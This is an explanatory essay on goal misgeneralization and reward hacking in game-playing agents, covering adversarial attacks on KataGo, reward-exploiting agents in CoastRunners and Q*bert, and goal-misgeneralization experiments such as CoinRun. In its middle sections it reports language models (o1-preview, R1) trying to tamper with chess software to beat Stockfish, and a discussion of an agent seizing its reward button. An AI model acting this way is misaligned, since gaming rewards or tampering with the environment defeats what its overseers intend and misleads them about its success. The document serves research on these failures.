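In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the retrained KataGo beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project page. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against retrained networks, and its win rate rose again, to 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It used a slightly different version of the same attack.

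Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* To test KataGo's own approach, they attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much of the special training. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type learned to judge groups of stones by a local method that failed on large rings.

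| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | New version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, unrelated to rings | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
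| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, attacks took more compute and often weakened when the defender searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the table's first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. In the arms race, KataGo with at least 16 visits per move usually beat the adversaries it had already met. But a new adversary could win again with a small change to the shape of the ring or the stones inside it, although a human player would find the new version no harder to deal with.

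Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem is self-play itself. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and way of evaluating positions may never have a reason to explore certain mistakes. Training the agent against many different strategies, as population methods do, or letting an adversary choose the situations it trains on might do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a version of the second approach that picks opponents and environments together.

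AlphaZero and KataGo both played the game they had trained on, but their results support different conclusions about the second premise. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, an unfamiliar opponent, so its record does not depend on meeting exactly the same situations as in training. KataGo lost to opponents that looked for unfamiliar positions, which shows that a superhuman record can depend on opponents not doing so.

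### What happens when the game itself changes

Other experiments changed the game as well as the positions. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, two players try to get four in a row on a 7-by-7 board with one blocked square, the brick. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is. The researchers trained an AlphaZero agent for two weeks with the brick in the centre, at D4. Moving first, it won all 100 games against a strong program that looked two moves ahead and scored positions with hand-written rules. With the brick moved one square diagonally, to E5, it lost all 100. The results were the same with no search, 100 search steps or 1,000.

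E5 was an unusually bad square. The researchers also played 10 games with the brick on each of the 49 squares, and the agent won some of them. They compared this agent with others that had seen the brick on two or three squares in training.

| Brick squares in training | Wins out of 490, with 100 search steps | Wins out of 490, with 1,000 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 139 | 364 |
| D3, D4 | 306 | 415 |
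| C3, D3, D4 | 443 | 483 |

Training with the brick on just one more square, other than E5, also turned the agent's 0–100 result at E5 into 100–0. The agent therefore did not have to train on the exact situations it would face, but it did need some variety in training. The researchers suspect that the original agent had memorised winning moves and never learned what a brick does.

This also looks like a competence failure. The search applied the correct win condition even in the games the agent lost, and ten times as much search raised its wins from 139 to 364. More search would have helped much less if the agent had been pursuing a goal other than four in a row.

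Tamassia and Böhmer tested AlphaZero in mazes where a single agent walks from the top left to the bottom right of an 8-by-8 grid, through one gap in each of two walls. In training, one gap was on the left and the other on the right. In some tests the researchers swapped the sides, so the best route from training no longer worked. They also varied the planning budget, the number of positions the search may add to its tree before each step.

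Tamassia and Böhmer report discounted returns rather than success rates. Reaching the goal in t steps earns 0.95ᵗ, and failing to reach it within 100 steps earns 0. Since the goal is at least 14 steps away, no agent can score above about 0.49. When the gaps were swapped, standard AlphaZero's return stayed poor even with relatively large search budgets. A modified search, using a network trained the same way, solved the swapped mazes even with a small budget.

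The network still gave high values to squares near the old gap. Walking into a wall left the agent in place with no penalty except the discount, so each wasted step lowered the estimate by only 5%, and the search could use its whole budget simulating moves into the wall. The modified search reused earlier planning, always followed the highest estimate and never visited the same square twice in one simulated path. The last change mattered most, since without it returns dropped to zero or close to it at every budget tested, and even a search of 512 positions got stuck in front of the obstacle.

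The agent that keeps pushing at a closed gap shows another failure of competence, though it behaves much like the mouse that waits in an empty corner. Its network was out of date, and standard search was too slow to correct it. Tamassia and Böhmer got the agent to the goal by changing how it searched, without retraining the network.

### Whether the win rule hides wrong goals

The agents in these experiments might have shown no clear wrong goals only because their search still used the correct definition of success. Suppose a Go network had come to prefer capturing stones to winning. The search would still score every simulated line that reached the end of the game as a win or a loss by the rules, and enough of these results would outweigh the network's preference. Tamassia and Böhmer point out that a large enough planning budget would correct any error in the network. The KataGo results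 fit this pattern, though the correction is slow. The ring attack won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search and 973 of 1,000 at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 36 of 50.

However, agents also failed without search to supply the win rule. KataGo's network alone lost to the same ring attack, and the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe network alone lost all 100 games at E5. If search had been masking a wrong goal, turning it off should have made it possible to see that goal in the network's play.

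This is only weak evidence that the agents had not learned a wrong goal, because neither experiment was designed to find one. The researchers moved a brick or the gaps in a wall, but four in a row still won and the maze's exit stayed in the same corner. This is like moving the walls of the mouse's maze and leaving the cheese where it was. They also recorded wins and returns, which do not show what a losing agent was heading for.

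In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) trained agents to play the board game Monopoly against an opponent with hand-written rules, with no search to supply the win rule. They then made changes to the game that had never occurred in training, which they call open-world novelty. They raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut the rent on some to zero. The agents' win rate fell from about 48% to about 25%, then returned to about 50% after retraining under the new rules.

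Here the agent may have learned the wrong goal. The aim of Monopoly is to be the last player who is not bankrupt, and under the normal rules buying property is a good way to get there. An agent that had learned to collect property for its own sake would do well in training and then go bankrupt by buying overpriced or worthless streets. But an agent that did aim to stay solvent could make the same purchases if it had not learned to take the new prices into account.

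A fall in the win rate does not by itself favour either explanation. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly program that had no learned goal. It looked one step ahead and scored the outcome with a hand-written formula, which it updated when it noticed that prices or other details had changed. In tests for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, it won 76.5% of games against three standard opponents under the normal rules. When the order or grouping of properties changed, it won between 75% and 82%. Under the hardest of the changes that added new kinds of objects or actions, it won 28.9%. This drop was larger than the one Peng and colleagues saw, and a learned proxy goal could not have caused it.

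Researchers would need to look at what the learning agents bought to tell the two explanations apart. If an agent still paid full price for a street with no rent after search or experience had shown that the purchase made bankruptcy more likely, it would be hard to describe that agent as trying to stay solvent.

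## Exact win rules and closed sets of moves as a rival explanation

Monopoly still had an exact rule for winning after the changes to prices and rents. Chess and Go have one too, and this may explain why game agents have mostly done what their designers wanted, whether or not they were used in the conditions they trained in. The rule exactly matches the designers' goal, so an agent cannot score well without achieving it. The agent can also make only legal moves, so it cannot alter the score or disable its opponent.

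Whether a reward is exact depends on what the agent can do. In AlphaZero's training, a score of +1 always meant a win on the board, because only legal moves could lead to the final position. If AlphaZero had also been able to edit the stored position, the same rule would have given +1 for a checkmate produced by editing rather than by legal moves.

AlphaZero's record is no better as evidence about open worlds under this rival explanation, because exact scores are rare there and the possible actions are not fixed. But if AlphaZero behaved well because its reward was exact, designers of other agents should write better rewards and limit what their agents can do, whereas they should try to match training to use if the match between AlphaZero's own training and use explains its behavior.

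### Whether Go leaves room for a wrong goal

A more radical view is that capability and alignment, meaning being aimed at what the designers want, can hardly differ in Go. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a better agent is one that wins more often, and no single move looks aligned or misaligned. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, noted that people often judge Go agents on this one scale, but argued that the two qualities can differ.

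An agent that is best described as trying to win, but loses to moderately skilled players, is aligned but not very capable. AlexMennen suggests building a capable but unaligned agent by taking a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily and using tree search to steer games towards the positions it rates highly. This agent would be very good at making games turn out in some way other than a win. For example, it might lose every game while skilfully filling the board with symmetrical patterns.

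AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, could have behaved a little like this when its network overvalued a bad position, though searching further ahead would tend to expose the mistake. AlexMennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment, and that retraining the network loses some of each because the network only approximates what the search found.

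AlphaGo's play when it was ahead shows that the difference can matter in real games. The player with more points wins at Go, so "get as many points as possible" is a natural proxy goal. But AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, regardless of the margin, and it became known for safe moves that gave up points when it was ahead. Suppose one move wins 99% of the time, usually by 2 points, and another wins 90% of the time, usually by 20. An agent that aims to win would choose the first move, even though an agent that aims for points would choose the second.

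A player is ahead at some stage of almost every decisive game, so a preference for points would have made AlphaGo lose games in training, much as a preference for capturing pieces would in chess. AlphaGo's cautious play is therefore evidence that it had learned to win rather than to collect points. It could have learned the wrong goal, but it didn't because the reward was exact and training included many situations in which the two goals favored different moves. The same reward would have been inexact if the designers had wanted AlphaGo to win by large margins.

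The win rule also leaves some choices open. When two moves both guarantee a win, an agent could choose between them for any reason, such as preferring one pattern of stones, and this wouldn't matter to designers who care only about winning.

### Games where the score was a poor measure

In several well-known cases from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, agents were trained and used in the same game but did not do what their designers wanted, because the reward was badly chosen. A match between training and use is therefore not enough to ensure good behavior.

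OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect this goal well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

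DeepMind (2020) describes this as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are potential-based. With potential-based rewards, each state s has a number Φ(s), such as the boat's progress along the course, and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If we ignore discounting, these rewards add up to zero over a full circle, so the boat would get no extra reward for circling, whereas in CoastRunners it earned more points with every circle.

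*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports two exploits in the Atari game Q\*bert by agents trained with a different method, an evolution strategy. This method plays the game with 798 slightly altered copies of a network and combines the 50 best into the next version. One agent stopped trying to complete the level and kept jumping off the platform so that an enemy would follow it and die. The agent lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one.

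In Q\*bert, another agent completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. This triggered a bug that made the platforms blink, kept the next level from starting, and raised the score to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases, gives the previous record as about 24,000 and reports that even the game's original developers had not known of the bug.

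Training and testing were alike here, since games in both began with up to 30 random idle steps. The network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games and got a low score in those, but it scored so highly in the other eight that its average was still about 263,000. The premise that rewarded behaviour keeps earning reward held, although the rewarded behaviour was exploiting a bug.

A flaw in a reward can also go unnoticed until agents are good enough to reach it. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the score rolled over at one million, which the software running the game wrongly recorded as a reward of −1 million. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that no earlier agent had scored highly enough to trigger this error. The paper also reports that one version of its agent sacrificed lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life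 carried no penalty. The agent then often reached the end of a level with no lives to spare, where another bug stopped it from continuing.

Even when a board game has a simple win rule, a program can win without meeting it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 competition in which students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student's program had evolved to start with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Distance alone doesn't make a move illegal on an infinite board. For a game to be closed in practice, it needs a list of legal moves, and those moves must not be able to affect the computers that players run on. Chess is safer because a chess program never has to store more than 64 squares.

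Game agents also have a good record partly because designers correct the failures they see. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, calls this the usual agent debugging loop, in which designers train the agent, watch what it does and, if they dislike it, change the reward or the environment and train again. For CoastRunners, they might reward the boat for passing points along the course, or remove the targets. The Montezuma's Revenge researchers repaired the score and ended each game at the first death for the agent that sacrificed lives.

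This loop works better when the AI is deployed in the same game it trained on, because designers can then find and fix most problems before release. Using the same game can therefore help produce good behaviour even when the original reward was poor, if someone is watching and can tell what is wrong.

### When a proxy reward cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when maximising an imperfect reward can do harm. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

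J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy score but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never reduce the true return. The definition compares policies within a single environment, so it requires no distribution shift.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each equally. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and none for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom looks safe, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true score.

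That safety disappears if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The worse policy therefore gets the higher proxy score.

The same happens in every environment their Theorem 1 covers. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already score close to the best on the proxy does not help.

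The proof is simplest for policies that can take the past into account. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are unhackable and neither scores every policy the same. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. At the start of each run, an agent can choose the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. For any policy π, this mixture is as good as π under the true reward at some value λ = α, and under the proxy at some value λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards would be hackable. Therefore α always equals β, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

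AlphaZero's reward passes this test if its designers valued results exactly as they were scored in training. The test is so strict that the reward would fail it over a minor disagreement about draws. Suppose the designers thought a draw was worth half a win, and compare a policy that draws every game with one that wins 55% and loses 45%. The designers would value these policies at 0.5 and 0.10, while their training rewards would be 0 and 0.10. The two rankings are opposite, so the rewards are hackable, although few people would call an agent misaligned for playing to win.

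Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice, because training is sometimes very unlikely to find the policies on which the proxy and the true reward conflict. They also prove that when an agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists, though the designers' own proxy may not be one.

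They conclude that designers who rely on rewards should limit which policies are possible or how hard training optimises the reward. A closed set of moves is one such limit, and it rules out policies that would earn a win by altering the score. But it cannot fix a reward that is wrong for ordinary play. The CoastRunners agent could only steer a boat within the game, and it still found a lagoon where it could keep scoring points without finishing the race.

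### Chess with an open set of actions

In early 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested how language models play chess when they can do more than make legal moves. According to TIME, the researchers told seven models to beat Stockfish, a much stronger player than any of them, and ran hundreds of trials with each. The models had general access to a computer, and some tried to interfere with the software running the game instead of relying on their play.

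OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. None of the other models tried without hints from the researchers, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all. The researchers told TIME that the rates are approximate, because companies can change models without notice. They had seen higher rates for o1-preview in preliminary tests, and R1 may have done worse because heavy demand limited its thinking time.

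The rules of chess were as exact as in AlphaZero's matches, but the instruction to win was less exact, because the models could win in ways those rules do not cover. In one trial, o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". An agent that can only submit legal moves cannot win this way, whatever its goal. But most of the models had the same access and did not try to cheat, so access alone does not explain why some did.

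The experiment also can't isolate the effect of an open set of actions, because it differs from AlphaZero's matches in too many other ways. The models had not learned by playing chess against themselves, so their training did not match their use. They also faced a nearly impossible task. The researchers suspected that training by trial and error on difficult problems had made o1-preview and R1 more likely to look for loopholes.

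The way agents find exploits has changed since CoastRunners. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, says that earlier agents usually stumbled on exploits through random exploration, while recent models often reason about how they are evaluated. So a flaw that random play would almost never reach can still matter, because a model may work out that it exists.

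### Whether AlphaZero succeeded because games are hard to exploit

Byrnes's post responds to David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning. They proposed agents that learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on real-world measurements such as a user's sleep or exam results. Byrnes objected that agents could exploit any such reward. For example, if the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker.

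A commenter under the post argued that AlphaZero avoided this problem because it is easy to build games whose rewards agents cannot exploit, so enough data and self-play could train an agent far beyond human strength. The commenter thought mathematics was similar but programming was not, because models can earn rewards for code that doesn't work.

This gave the commenter some hope that developers might have to solve reward hacking before agents could become extremely capable. If a company assigned a million AI agents to AI research, and their reward favoured papers that looked good but were wrong, progress would stall until somebody fixed the reward.

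Byrnes replied that AlphaZero and similar agents had succeeded because existing learning algorithms were good enough for their problems. Better algorithms, he argued, would work in complicated, open-ended settings with little data and infrequent rewards, and would produce agents that could carry out a new kind of plan on the first try, as people did with the Moon landing. He took as proof that such algorithms are possible the fact that people learn in the real world rather than in an unexploitable game.

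Byrnes also thought that companies could work around exploits for a time without solving the underlying problem. They could have a person press a reward button only when sure that the work had succeeded, for example after the agent had earned a billion dollars. The commenter objected that relying on people to grade the work would remove most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the agent could still do the whole job, with a person checking only the result, and that this would work until the agent could seize the button.

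The two disagreed most about checking solutions. The commenter thought that in many fields it is much easier to check a solution than to find one, so the method could also support alignment research. Byrnes thought it would fail there because the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments, and people often accept wrong arguments about alignment.

Their explanations of AlphaZero's success are compatible. AlphaZero reached a high score because it used suitable algorithms, and that score meant good chess because the reward could not be exploited. Later evidence gives less support to the hope that exploits will hold capability back, because *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes exploits in the most advanced models.

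If the commenter is right about games, AlphaZero's success is also a biased example. Pure reinforcement learning could reach superhuman strength most easily where rewards were exact, so its most famous successes would come mainly from such domains. They would be weak evidence about agents with poorer rewards, even if those agents were used in exactly the conditions they trained in. Byrnes also holds that a correct reward would not be enough, because an agent's learned values may be wrong about unfamiliar plans.

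### The cases by reward and distribution

The table groups the cases by whether training matched use and whether the reward captured the intended goal. It lists AlphaZero's matches under distribution shift because Stockfish was an unfamiliar opponent, although the shift was mild. The language models received no reward during the chess experiment, so the table classifies them by the instruction to win instead.

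| | Training and use alike | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact reward** | AlphaZero in self-play learned to win. AlphaGo, when ahead, gave up points to make winning safer. The mouse reached cheese that was always in the corner, whichever goal it had learned. | AlphaZero beat Stockfish. KataGo lost to trained adversaries, and the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent lost when the brick moved, both apparently through lack of skill. The Monopoly agents won less often after price changes, for unclear reasons. The mouse ignored cheese outside the corner. |
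| **Inexact reward** | The CoastRunners boat circled for points. The Q\*bert agents exploited enemies and a bug. The Montezuma's Revenge agent sacrificed lives. The five-in-a-row program crashed its opponents. | Some language models tried to tamper with the game when told to beat Stockfish. |

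## Experiments that separate the proxy goal from the intended one

Researchers can take a feature that always accompanied the reward in training, separate the two, and record which one the agent goes to. This is a cleaner experiment than the tic-tac-toe and Monopoly ones. Moving the brick in tic-tac-toe changed how an agent could win but not what counted as winning, and the fall in the Monopoly agents' win rate did not show what they were buying. Langosco and colleagues were the first to report such an experiment with game-playing agents, at a conference in 2022. Shah and colleagues added more examples the same year.

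### Moving the coin, the cheese and the line

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, while the rest of the layout changed from level to level. After training, they put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged its way to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

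Scores alone understate this failure, because an agent on its way to the right often touches the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding hazards better. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's average reward. But in Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had a little influence.

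The failure was easy to reduce. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often in testing. The effect is large for such a weak signal. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in more than half of the random levels, so it would lose less than 1% of the reward available in training. Under Theorem 1, a near-optimal policy can lose that much, but training in CoinRun mostly did not produce such a policy. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

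In Langosco and colleagues' first maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around it. The larger the region, the better the mice did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Placing cheese near the corner may do little to correct this because a mouse can head for the corner, pick up the cheese when it gets close, and lose only a few steps.

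In the second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place each time, so it could not rely on location. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs where the only route to the gem passed through the line.

In the third game, Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is collecting keys, which the agent needs to open chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense, but in testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of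 collected keys that the game shows in a corner of the screen.

### Longer runs and a misleading partner

An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations by playing for longer. In Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld, an agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is therefore to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

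One agent trained only in 25-step runs, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step runs, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step runs. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and "always prefer shields". The training rewards were enough to tell these goals apart, because the agent had been rewarded for eating apples and never for collecting shields. But an agent that overvalued shields still did well enough within 25 steps. An agent trained on 100-step runs, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step runs.

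Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce the failure, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little information about how common it is. The agent that followed its partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order is an exception. They took that agent from earlier research on learning by imitation and describe its failure as one found "in the wild".

While that agent was training, its partner always knew the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through a run, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The agent was never rewarded for following, although a separate part of its training taught it to predict where the partner was. It could observe its past rewards, so when the partner led it in the wrong order, it had evidence of the mistake after the first penalty, but it kept following.

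### A statistical test for goal-directed behaviour

To say that these agents have wrong goals, we need a way to tell a wrong goal from no goal. Langosco and colleagues based theirs on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), which formalises a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People find it more helpful to explain a planet's path by physical mechanism, and an animal's by what the animal believes and wants. In the formal version, a device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent is described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, then gives the probability of each description from behaviour alone.

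Let τ be a path through the environment, R a possible reward function and d a possible device. The two descriptions assign the path the probabilities

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions, and

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices,

where η is the probability assigned to each R or d in advance. A popular choice makes p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that paths with more reward are more probable. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

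The test works because knowing a goal lets us predict a long path from very little information. If a device is equally likely to make any of four moves in each of 15 squares, the chance of any particular 15-step path is about one in a billion. Direct routes to a square become likely, and most other paths unlikely, when that square is the device's only target.

Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a small grid where each accessible square was a possible goal. Lower numbers in the table's middle columns mean more probable paths.

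| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that went to the old position counts as an agent, but the one that got stuck does not. However, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for all possible goals. For CoinRun and the other games, the researchers instead proposed a plausible proxy and checked whether the behaviour fitted it. They also point out that the framework does not naturally fit systems of several agents, which seriously limits its use for chess or Go.

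### Predicting preferences from training

By 2026, researchers were trying to predict which goal a given course of training would produce. Jason Brown and Edward Young published one such study in May, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents to reach an object in a small maze, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. In a second stage, they trained eight copies of each agent, each copy on a different object, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

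Each agent was tested in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each agent had 100 runs per pair, and its preference was the share of runs in which it reached one object before the other. Training had not rewarded a consistent order of preference among objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

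To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, as in the Elo system for rating chess players, with

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The average excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Two dozen scores therefore summarised most of an agent's choices, including many between objects it had never seen in training.

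Agents also kept earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning of the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross.

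Brown and Young's explanation is a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million adjustable values with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the study, and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version, an object's value v is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape, and the modelled chance of reaching it is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The simulated training raises

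J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The second term favours some randomness, and τ sets how much. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so training stops when v reaches 1/τ. Until then, all the change goes to the features of the goal object. Suppose 1/τ is 1.4 and every number starts at 0. Training on a red cross then raises "red" and "cross" to 0.7 each. The table shows what happens with two stages.

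| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the old goal persists because nothing in the second stage lowers the value of its features. In the third, "red" has already brought the red cross halfway to 1.4, so training adds less value to "cross". Reversing the order, as in the last row, makes the agent value the other shape more.

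The full model adds a matrix that makes some features quicker to learn than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, it predicted the more frequent choice 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low on held-out agents. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents far better than chance.

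It was important to know everything an agent had trained on, but the order mattered much less, and less than the case studies suggest. A version of the model that treated both training stages as simultaneous scored 87.10% and 78.58%, barely worse than the original. A version that considered only the last stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%.

### Whether the reward ever favoured colour or shape

Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Neither preference came from the training reward, because an agent earned the same reward whether it sought its target's shape or its colour. Langosco and colleagues accept that choosing the yellow gem over the red line would be correct if the designers wanted yellow objects. They call the behaviour goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent is meant to collect lines.

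Something other than the reward must have determined whether agents followed colour or shape. To find it, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

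They then trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the mazes it sees. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the alternative was a green line, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. All the agents had earned their reward by reaching a yellow line, and most stayed competent in the new mazes.

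The explanation lies in how computers store colour. Each point in an image has a red, a green and a blue value, and pure yellow has high red and green values and no blue. An agent can find a yellow line by looking at the red values, the green values or both. If it uses only the green values, a green line looks the same to it as the yellow line it trained on, so it may appear to prefer lines to yellow things. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek put the objects on a black background and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly between them. An agent's preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line, though some agents seemed to respond to shape.

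So "things with a high green value" describes what many of these agents had learned to seek more accurately than "yellow things" or "lines", and few designers would think to test for it. Rare seeds can produce stranger results. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained even a hundred agents would probably never see that behaviour.

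Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so these results also weaken theirs. They reply that their many overlapping courses of training serve a similar purpose to using several seeds. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but less so for their case studies of individual agents.

### Whether "goal" is more than a description

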